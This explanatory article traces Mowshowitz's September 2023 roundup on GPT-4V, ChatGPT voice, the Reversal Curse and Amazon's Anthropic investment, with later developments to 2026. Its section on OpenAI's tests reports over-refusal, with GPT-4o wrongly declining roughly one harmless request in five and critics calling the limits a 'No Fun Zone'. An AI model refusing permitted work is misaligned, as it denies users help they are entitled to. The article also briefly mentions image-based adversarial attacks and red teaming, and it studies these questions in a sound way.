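# AI #31 "It Can Do What Now?": GPT-4V, ChatGPT's voice and Amazon's investment in Anthropic, September 2023

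## The roundup and the state of language models in September 2023

*AI #31: It Can Do What Now?* is an instalment of a weekly roundup of artificial intelligence news by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. It came out on 28 September 2023 on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about the dangers of AI write. Earlier that week, OpenAI had begun adding image input and a voice to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

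Mowshowitz came to AI from games. He won a professional Magic: The Gathering tournament in Tokyo in 2001 and entered the card game's Hall of Fame in 2007, according to his profile on Magic.gg. A later Fortune article described him, at 41, testing a card game with two business partners. He comments on AI as a well-read outsider. Each roundup collects the week's papers, products, hearings and Twitter arguments, with anything from a sentence to several paragraphs on each. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who gets early copies, said one was fifty pages long.

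Most of the headings recur from week to week. Issue 31 opens with the OpenAI and Microsoft news, then turns to "mundane utility", Mowshowitz's phrase for ordinary usefulness, with lists of what language models do well and what they do badly. It then covers images, deepfakes, jobs and investment, followed by regulation, the arguments over whether AI will kill everyone, and some jokes. The Reversal Curse and chess, both discussed below, have their own headings.

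### How the models were made

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. Its developers start with a very large body of writing and adjust the model's internal numbers until the predictions are good. For GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, that writing included right and wrong answers to maths problems and good and bad reasoning, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-4*. After this training, a model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. RLHF makes a model usable but not cleverer. OpenAI found that it did not improve GPT-4's exam scores and, without active effort, lowered them.

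Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Prediction error falls so smoothly as compute increases that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error on a body of code from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute. It was harder to predict which skills would come with the lower error. People single out frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, partly because nobody fully knows what a new one can do before it is tried.

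Developers do some of the testing themselves. Before releasing a model, they have people deliberately look for harmful or faulty behaviour, which is called red teaming. More than 50 experts did this for GPT-4. Developers also publish a system card, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards at release.

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, in this case text and images. GPT-4 was multimodal from the start, but for six months ChatGPT's users could only give it text. GPT-4V is GPT-4 with image input. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) explains that the model was trained in the same way as GPT-4, through next-word prediction and human feedback, on images as well as text.

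### A fortnight of releases

The run began with DALL-E 3, a new version of OpenAI's image generator that users would direct through ChatGPT. *OpenAI Teases DALL-E 3 Text-to-Image Generator Built Into ChatGPT* (2023) reported on 21 September that subscribers would get it in October. The same day, at an event in New York, Microsoft (2023) announced that it would combine its AI assistants into a single Copilot. Windows users would get it from 26 September, and enterprise customers would get the version for Microsoft's office software on 1 November. Mowshowitz conflated the two releases and gave the November date for "Windows Copilot". He was wary of it because Microsoft and Google had both long promised an assistant that could draw on everything a user had written and received, and neither had delivered one.

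The issue takes its title from an announcement OpenAI made on 25 September. *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) promised that paying users would be able to show ChatGPT photographs and talk with it aloud within two weeks. Two days later ChatGPT regained access to the web through Microsoft's search engine Bing, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the internet to search for up-to-date information* (2023) reported. Until then its information had stopped at September 2021. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI did not even write a blog post about the change. Mowshowitz gave it one line.

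Carter's *ChatGPT Can Once Again Browse the Internet for Up-to-date Information* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing "We are so back". Mowshowitz opened the issue with that phrase and its counterpart in an internet joke, "it's so over". The new features delighted him, but he wrote that they also brought the end "that much closer", and that at some point the alternation between "back" and "over" turns into "more of a we-all-die thing".

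Altman had also joked on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level ability in every area, internally. Mowshowitz knew it was a joke but still disliked it. It reminded him of Ronald Reagan's quip about bombing Russia in five minutes. He thought a person could joke about anything, but only if they were a comedian.

### Why September

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022. In March 2023 it showed image input as a research preview and gave it to one partner, Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind and low-vision people. Most of ChatGPT's users first encountered this existing ability half a year later and were astonished by it.

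Microsoft and Google began adding image features to their chatbots before ChatGPT gained them in September. On 18 July, Microsoft began letting anyone upload pictures to its Bing chatbot, which used GPT-4 to interpret them, as the company explains in *Furthering our AI ambitions* (2023). Google had begun adding similar features to some versions of its chatbot Bard in May, according to Scientific American's *The Latest AI Chatbots Can Handle Text, Images and Sound*.

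That week, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI, Amazon's Anthropic Investment, and the Roman Empire with Zvi Mowshowitz*, Labenz asked Mowshowitz about the timing of OpenAI's release. Mowshowitz answered that OpenAI "clearly could have done it earlier", and that it had also held GPT-4 back for eight months. He was sure that one reason for the delay was fear of adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an image to make the model misbehave.

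Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was hurrying because of pressure from three rivals. Anthropic's Claude 2 was free, read PDFs and took in far more text at once. He thought Meta's Llama 2 was not that good, but anyone could build on it, and OpenAI would rather they built on ChatGPT. Google was about to release Gemini, a model designed to be multimodal from the start. Four weeks earlier, in *AI #27*, he had predicted that Gemini would arrive in December and beat GPT-4. He reasoned that a company about to lose its lead in the underlying model has to add features fast and lock in its users. He made the same point more briefly in *AI #31*, writing that a week earlier he could have understood someone making do with Claude 2, but that the case for it was now much harder to make, and he was sure OpenAI intended this.

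Mowshowitz inferred all of this and cited no one inside OpenAI. The company's own explanation was that gradual release gives it time to improve its safeguards. His point about competition is more convincing, since two large companies already offered image input to the public. His point about attacks fits less well with July, when Microsoft released GPT-4's image reading to the public despite OpenAI's fears. OpenAI did test attacks through images before the September launch, so the worry was real, but it may not explain the six-month delay.

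### What the models got wrong

On the podcast, Labenz and Mowshowitz described mixed results with these tools. Labenz had just added a feature to an app in React, a programming framework he hadn't used before, and thought ChatGPT might have made him ten times faster. Mowshowitz got the wrong syntax and the wrong libraries the last time he tried coding with it, and an expert programmer he knew found it barely useful. When asked to modify an existing graph, DALL-E drew a new, stylised picture. Claude 2 could take in about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but lost track of material as the text got longer, and Mowshowitz advised staying under half that limit.

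A stranger weakness came from a paper of that month. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that a model which learns "A is B" in training does not thereby learn "B is A". They used invented celebrities, so that no model could have met them before. One was Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts put the name first and thirty others put the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. Another thirty appeared both ways round, to give the model a chance to notice that facts can be turned about. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this, meaning that they trained an existing model further, and asked it questions in wordings it had not seen. The largest version gave these shares of correct answers:

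| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

A model that scored zero could still have learned something if it gave the right name a higher probability without producing it. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the set. They found no significant difference in twelve runs across four model sizes, and in eleven runs the correct name was, if anything, slightly less likely. A dataset more than ten times larger did not help, and neither did switching to Meta's Llama.

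Their test on real people is better known but weaker. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it correctly named 79% of them, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked to name the child of each of those parents, GPT-4 succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. It could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The two percentages have different bases, because the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction. The team also couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid giving information about private individuals. Llama models without such training were also better at naming parents than children, so that training is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

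The failure disappears when the prompt states that "A is B". GPT-4 then infers "B is A" without trouble, so the problem lies in how training stores facts. Browsing should help in some cases, because the text of a fetched page becomes part of the prompt.

Mowshowitz called it "a very obvious error". He acknowledged that people also recall some things better in one direction, but said their success in the other is not zero. He passed on an explanation from Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models and was not surprised. Nanda said a model holds such facts in something like a lookup table, where an entry under "Tom Cruise" leads to his mother but nothing creates a matching entry under "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". He could not think of a fix. Berglund and colleagues suggested a similar mechanism, in which training on "A is B" adjusts what the model holds about A so as to predict B, but nothing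 in that step rewards the model for predicting A from B.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, drew a much larger conclusion, writing that the result "seriously undermines large language models". He pointed out that he had been describing failures of this kind since 1998. Mowshowitz thought the critique had real substance but left open how worrying it was.

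Later work suggests that Marcus had found a real defect, but only in one way of training, and Nanda's missing fix took months to find. Within two months *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traced much of the effect to the training objective. GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text as well as by continuing it, got about 80% on reversed facts where Llama got 0%, and a different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Then Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, forwards and backwards, with names left intact. For the same compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones. The team also explained that more data had not solved the problem because most facts are rare, even on the whole internet, and may never appear in the other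 order.

Mowshowitz found a similar puzzle in chess. The week before, he had reported that GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a cheap OpenAI model with relatively little RLHF, played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player. In issue 31 he added that the rating, and the model's record of making only legal moves, held in positions that could plausibly come up in a game. If each side began with ten random moves, the model broke down and started to suggest illegal ones. A club player might play such positions badly but would still know how the pieces move. Mowshowitz attributed the difference to pattern matching.

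GPT-4 had trouble with tic-tac-toe, but it could write a program to solve the game and use the result, a workaround that was less neat for chess. Mowshowitz found that impressive "in a different way". He did not think it excused the original failure, though he accepted that anyone judging the system had to count what it could do with its tools.

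## How ChatGPT's image and voice features worked and were tested

### A spoken exchange, step by step

In September 2023, ChatGPT used three separate programs to answer a spoken question. First, Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, turned the recording into text. The language model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, then wrote a reply, as it would to a typed question. Finally, a new text-to-speech model read the reply aloud in one of five voices, which OpenAI had created with professional actors. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, lists the voices as Juniper, Sky, Cove, Ember and Breeze.

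The language model in the middle received no sound, so a sincere "great" and a sarcastic one reached it as the same word. Each program also had to wait for the one before, so a reply took about 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In systems that take turns, a small model also had to estimate when the user had finished speaking, as two OpenAI engineers later explained in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026). An early estimate cut the user off, and a late one made the conversation drag.

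In 2024 OpenAI replaced the chain with GPT-4o, a single neural network that takes in speech and produces it directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it responded in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice. The 2023 chain could not have done this, because the program that spoke never received a recording of the user. OpenAI added a second program that blocks the output if it is not in an approved voice.

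GPT-4o still waited for users to finish speaking before it replied. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026 according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, listens and speaks at the same time. Users can interrupt it, and it can say "mm hmm" while they talk. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) reports an early finding by Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, that the new model interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier systems did. The figure comes from a customer and appears in a product announcement, but it is consistent with the design. For harder questions, GPT-Live uses a text model such as GPT-5.5, which works in the background while the conversation continues. This partly restores the 2023 split between the program that produces speech and the one that works out the answer, except that the speech program now processes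 the user's voice directly and doesn't have to stop and wait.

Mowshowitz expected many people to love talking to ChatGPT, but didn't expect to love it himself. He was annoyed that he could only choose from five pleasant voices. He wanted Morgan Freeman, or Douglas Rain, who voiced the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and suggested that OpenAI could charge extra. OpenAI had a good reason not to let users choose any voice, because its speech model could copy one from a few seconds of audio, which would be useful to fraudsters. It therefore limited the technology to voice chat and a few partners, such as Spotify, which was using it to translate podcasts into other languages in the hosts' voices. Licensing voices from their owners would have avoided most of this risk, so Mowshowitz's idea of a paid extra was not unreasonable.

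He was more serious about the idea of ChatGPT as everyone's therapist. He thought the people discussing it often lacked a sense that this was "super scary". He saw great potential for good and also "some rather obvious catastrophic failure modes", which he did not list, though he did point out that therapists hold a powerful position and that their profession has many strict rules. He could also have argued that ChatGPT receives only a transcript of what the user says, so it cannot hear that somebody is crying.

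### What people did with pictures

A language model works on lists of numbers that stand for words. To make it handle images, developers can turn a picture into lists of the same kind, which the model processes together with the question. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) explains that LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, works this way. OpenAI did not publish the details of GPT-4V's design.

Users could upload one or more photographs and, on a phone, draw on them to show ChatGPT where to look. OpenAI suggested photographing a grill that wouldn't start, the contents of a fridge before dinner, or a child's maths problem with the difficult part circled. Mowshowitz listed uses closer to office work, including reading bad handwriting, turning a team's whiteboard notes into code, and writing code to reproduce the look of a page from a picture of it. The last two impressed people because nobody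 had to describe the image in words before the model could start. OpenAI warned that the model read English text well but did poorly with some other languages, especially those with non-Roman scripts.

OpenAI had also sharply limited what ChatGPT would tell users about people in pictures. Mowshowitz took this to mean that it "really, really will not let you have any fun", and wondered how far the "No Fun Zone" would extend. He also asked what the plan was for attacks made through images. OpenAI reported that its launch safeguards had refused every such attack in an internal test, which was the target.

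### OpenAI's own evidence

The system card's best evidence about everyday use came from Be My Eyes, whose users began testing Be My AI in March 2023. The tool uses GPT-4V to describe photographs from a blind person's phone. Nearly 200 people took part in the pilot, which ran until early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day, or about 1.5 each. Their continued use suggests that they found the descriptions at least somewhat useful, but these figures do not show how often the descriptions were right.

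The model's descriptions were sometimes wrong. One tester complained that it "very confidently" described a menu item that was not there. A sighted person would notice this at once, but the tool's intended users were the least able to check it. OpenAI reported that such errors became noticeably rarer and milder during the test, though it gave no rates. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and it let them switch to a human volunteer at any time.

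The testers also argued more convincingly against heavy restrictions than Mowshowitz did. Many wanted to know what they, their relatives and strangers in social media posts looked like, which sighted people can learn from a glance or a mirror. OpenAI worried about privacy and about bias in the model's descriptions, but it accepted the testers' argument and began designing an exception that would let Be My AI describe faces without naming anyone.

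More than a thousand people tried GPT-4V in a separate three-month test for developers. OpenAI sampled their requests from July and August. A fifth of these asked for a general description or explanation, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" Others asked for medical diagnoses or advice on medication, so OpenAI knew before the launch that users would make such requests.

OpenAI then measured the refusal rate, the share of test requests of a given kind that a model declines. One kind asked the model to identify people in pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI's own employees, who represented private individuals. Another asked for help with something illegal. A third asked for what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences, conclusions that nothing in the picture or text supports, such as which of two people is more dangerous. OpenAI also checked whether refusals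 for two of these kinds were concise, as it wanted.

| Request | Refusal rate | Refusals in the right style, before and after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a person | More than 98% | Not reported |
| Give illicit advice | 97.2% | 44.4%, then 72.2% |
| Make an ungrounded inference about a person | 100% | 7.5%, then 50% |

These are high rates, but OpenAI wrote and ran the tests itself and reported the percentages without saying how many requests it tested. Nobody outside the company could repeat the tests. At a rate of 97.2%, the model still answered about one illicit request in 36, which could mean many answers in a product with millions of users.

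The rates also leave out the harmless requests that the model refused. A model that declined every request would score 100% in all three rows, so the table doesn't show whether Mowshowitz was right about the No Fun Zone. OpenAI described the refusals concerning people as "fairly broad but imperfect". A year later, it tested whether GPT-4o avoided refusing too much. The model scored 0.81 for text and 0.82 for speech, which suggests that it wrongly refused nearly one request in five. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify speakers by their voices, though it could still say who had originally spoken a famous line. The released model correctly refused 98% of the time but correctly complied only 83% of the time. OpenAI didn't publish the same pair of figures for GPT-4V, so readers can't judge how often its caution led it to refuse harmless requests.

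Outside experts also looked for faults in how GPT-4V read images. In scientific diagrams, it sometimes merged two neighbouring labels into a term that does not exist. It missed mathematical symbols and misread colours and positions. It failed to recognise fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their molecules, but it sometimes identified poisonous mushrooms correctly, which could lead someone to trust it.

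GPT-4V could make a particularly dangerous mistake with medical scans by confusing the patient's left and right. By convention, doctors read a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left. GPT-4V could also answer the same question about a scan correctly one time and wrongly the next. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function.

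In another test, testers showed GPT-4V the flags of two American states and asked which state to move to. It favoured whichever flag came first, and its advice changed when they swapped the flags. The question has no correct answer, but a user who asked it only once could not have known that the order of the flags had decided the advice.

### Tests by outsiders

The most detailed early account from outside OpenAI came from Microsoft, its partner and investor. In *The Dawn of LMMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of GPT-4V on flow charts, X-rays, car damage, IQ puzzles, online shopping and other subjects. They wrote new questions and tried to use pictures that were either not online or dated from after April 2023, so that the model could not answer from memory. They also found that it understood arrows and circles drawn on a picture, so a user could point at something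 instead of describing it.

Yang and colleagues wrote that GPT-4V showed "impressive human-level capabilities" in many areas. But they chose their examples because they were interesting, ran few quantitative tests, and warned that some results might depend on a carefully written prompt. Their report, with more than 120 figures, is a good catalogue of what GPT-4V could do at least once, but it doesn't measure how often the model would succeed again.

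Two months after the launch, Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4V on MMMU, a collection of 11,500 questions from university exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with pictures that range from sheet music to chemical structures. GPT-4V got 55.7% right. Random guessing would have scored about 24%, and the best open models of the time scored about 34%. Ninety final-year students, who could consult their textbooks, answered 900 of the questions in their own subjects. The lowest group score was 76.2% and the highest was 88.6%. These scores are well above GPT-4V's, though the comparison is approximate because the students answered only part of the test.

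Yue and colleagues also gave text-only models either a caption of each picture or the text that a separate program had extracted from it, but neither helped much. A caption written without knowledge of the question may omit the detail needed to answer it, which is a good argument for building vision into the model. They then examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes and attributed 35% to misperceiving the picture, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning.

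Scores on MMMU soon rose, and GPT-4o reached 69.1%, according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). By late 2026 researchers were learning more from questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, some with pictures. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

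Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test. Extra time to reason helped a great deal with text but far less with pictures. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had failed, so it shows where the remaining failures are but doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

Other tests from the same autumn found something similar. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) traced 53% of 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive questions about pictures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something that the picture implied but did not show. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models got the same 16% of its 2,876 questions about basic visual skills wrong in all three runs. The shares of errors in these tests and in MMMU are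 not directly comparable because the questions are so different. Still, the most likely interpretation is that knowledge and reasoning have improved faster than sight since 2023, as today's models can pass exams that GPT-4V would have failed but still miscount mugs.

### Finding where a photo was taken

One reassurance about location privacy in the system card no longer holds up. OpenAI wrote that in most cases GPT-4V could identify, at best, the city where a photo was taken, and that this made it less likely that someone could find a person's exact location with the model alone.

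By August 2025 some models could do better. Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public sources, tested 24 models on its own holiday photos, and the Global Investigative Journalism Network republished the results as *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. OpenAI's o4-mini-high named the correct street from a picture of a city with skyscrapers, but the newer GPT-5, in its "Thinking" mode, put the same street in the wrong country. Google's AI Mode did best overall. Most of the models made something up at some point.

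In a larger and harder test, *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world and removed any that showed a famous landmark or gave the location away directly. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, while GPT-5 mini placed 17% and 48.4%. Both are smaller, cheaper models, so the best ones may do better. In *GeoContext* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got within a kilometre and named somewhere more specific than a city in 52.6% of trials, though some of those trials included hints about the location.

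OpenAI's literal claim just about holds for the photos that Shi and colleagues used, since Gemini still failed to place three-quarters of them within one kilometre. But the claim no longer justifies the comfort OpenAI drew from it, because a stalker with a dozen photos of the same person needs to locate only one. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) lists identification and tracking among the main dangers. OpenAI's claim was about the model alone, whereas Shi and colleagues assumed an attacker whose model could also search the web, which is how people now use these models.

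The models locate photographs more accurately than some humans, but not the best players. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 kilometres, against 996 kilometres for the human comparison. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess a location from street photographs. The reigning world champion named the right country 97.3% of the time and the best model 91.2%. The models were also worse at explaining their guesses. They tended to pick a place first and then justify it, sometimes with details that were not in the picture. That matters to investigators, who have to show why a location is right.

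In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Bellingcat also tested that claim. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) found big improvements but concluded that humans "remain key". The same technology may also help people hide where their photos were taken. Shi and colleagues built a tool that alters small revealing details in a photo before its owner posts it, which cut the proportion of photos that Gemini could place within a kilometre from 25.7% to 3.8%.

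## How Amazon's investment in Anthropic was built and what came of it

On 25 September 2023, the day OpenAI announced ChatGPT's new features, Amazon and Anthropic announced a partnership. In a few short paragraphs of *AI #31*, Mowshowitz predicted the deal would prove "absurdly good" for Amazon, thought it bad news for anyone hoping to avoid a race between AI developers, and doubted Anthropic could meet the timetable in its own pitch to investors.

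### The terms

Amazon paid $1.25 billion up front and took an option to invest $2.75 billion more, which it used in March 2024. It received a minority stake but no seat on Anthropic's board.

Anthropic chose Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's division that rents out computing power, as its primary cloud provider. According to Amazon, Anthropic planned to run most of its work there, including safety research. It would use two kinds of chip designed by Amazon, Trainium for training models and Inferentia for running them, and help develop their successors. Companies could already use Claude through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers. Anthropic now promised to put its future models there too and give AWS customers early access to features for adapting Claude to their own data.

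Amazon has since invested twice more, and each time the commercial agreement has grown as well.

| Announced | Amazon's money | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Up to $4 billion | AWS becomes its primary cloud provider |
| November 2024 | A further $4 billion | AWS also becomes its primary training partner |
| 2026 | $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial milestones | More than $100 billion of spending on AWS over ten years |

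The work on chips may have been valuable to Amazon, which needed a demanding customer to show that Trainium could train a frontier model. When Amazon announced its 2026 investment, it said the two companies' engineers were in touch almost daily and Anthropic was using a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips.

### A loan that turns into shares

Amazon invested in Anthropic in 2023 by buying convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares under agreed conditions. Its first $8 billion all took this form, GeekWire reported. A note often converts when the borrower reaches a milestone, such as a large funding round. Amazon converted some of its notes in early 2025, around the time Anthropic raised $3.5 billion from other investors.

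The notes became non-voting preferred stock, which gave Amazon a share of Anthropic's value but no say in its decisions. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon gets one share for about every $2.09 it lent under some of the notes and about every $5.05 under the others. By comparison, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026.

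When notes convert at a fixed price, a rise in the share price makes them more valuable to the lender, and the borrower has to record a larger liability. Anthropic's accounts therefore showed a "loss" of about $80 billion that involved no spending, as Mowshowitz explained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his commentary on the company's prospectus. He put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion.

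### How part of the money comes back

Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power and buys much of it from Amazon. Suppose, for illustration, that Amazon invests $100 and Anthropic spends $60 of it on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which costs Amazon $40 to provide. Amazon has then spent a net $80, but it can report $60 of sales and holds a claim on Anthropic that it bought for $100. The investment is therefore cheaper than it looks, and demand for AWS looks stronger than it would if every customer paid with its own money.

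By 2026 Anthropic had committed to pay Amazon far more than Amazon had invested in it. Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026) that Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, that is $11 billion a year, so Anthropic would take about 20 months to pay Amazon the roughly $18 billion it had invested by then. Amazon has to build data centres and chips to earn this money, so it is far from pure profit. The payments are also less circular than they were in 2023, because Anthropic now has large revenue of its own, $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

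Amazon also earns some money from that income. Many customers buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Such sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic said in 2023 that Amazon's investment would not change its governance. The statement referred mainly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company had described publicly only the week before. The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic designed it to elect more directors over time, until it chose a majority of the board. Anthropic intended these directors to be able to put safety before profit when the two conflicted.

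Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law allows directors to consider more than profit, and the Trust's trustees have the power to replace them if they don't.

In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public, the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, as loops explained in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). One of the four was vacant, which left three directors in the Trust's seats and three in the others, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might change or abolish it.

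The share listing added new classes of stock. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, the company set out who would vote on what:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters and on the other directors |
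| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

Public investors together can't outvote the founders on general matters. Amazon can't gain votes by holding its shares, because Class N stock generally becomes Class A only when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

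Anthropic therefore kept its word about Amazon, which still has no vote after three years and $18 billion of investment. But Anthropic's governance changed in 2026 in favour of the founders. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that they will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. That makes the Trust a weaker check than its majority of board seats suggests, because the founders are the people it would most need to restrain.

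He also thought that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Two appointments in 2026 fit that description, because both new trustees are distinguished but neither made his name in AI safety. They are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose arrival Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

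### What the competition authorities concluded

Even without votes, Amazon could influence Anthropic as its supplier, its sales channel and one of its largest investors. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States examined the partnership.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it could not investigate the deal as a merger. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies did not together meet the alternative test of a 25% share of supply. The authority therefore did not decide whether the partnership was good or bad for competition.

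In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the deals required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and gave the investors various rights to be consulted or to exert some control. The staff warned that such partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other developers to obtain, make it costly for a developer to change cloud provider, and give the investors sensitive information that rivals lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

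Anthropic has since confirmed part of this concern in its prospectus, which describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and acknowledges that their cloud marketplaces let them see its prices and commercial terms. Amazon sells its own Nova models to some of the same customers. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she led the agency, told Axios in the week of the listing that the investors' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. But a conflict of interest does not prove harm, and Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly despite it.

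### An "absurdly good" deal

Mowshowitz compared Amazon's deal with Google's purchase of DeepMind and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. He predicted that other companies would regret not having bid more, and he was right that the price was low.

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. Including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, the offering came to 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold a small part of these, and Anthropic sold the rest. At the offering price, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company, were worth about $161 billion. Amazon had not converted all its notes. The notes can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive that limit for the listing. Full conversion would give it about 3.48 billion shares, or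 23.6%, worth about $289 billion at the same price, or about 16 times the $18 billion it invested.

Anthropic's valuation was not public in September 2023, and the guess on Labenz's podcast that week was $8 billion. Its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Dividing $1.75 trillion by $8 billion gives a much larger multiple, roughly 219, but it relies on a guess about the starting valuation.

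Amazon made less than 219 times its money, even if the guess was right, because part of the growth in Anthropic's total value was cash from selling new shares. That cash does not make the older shares more valuable, and Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it went public. The growth in price per share is therefore a better measure. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day, so the notes that convert at $2.09 had grown about 46-fold and those at $5.05 about 19-fold. Amazon also invested more than half of its money much later and at far higher prices, with $10 billion going into non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

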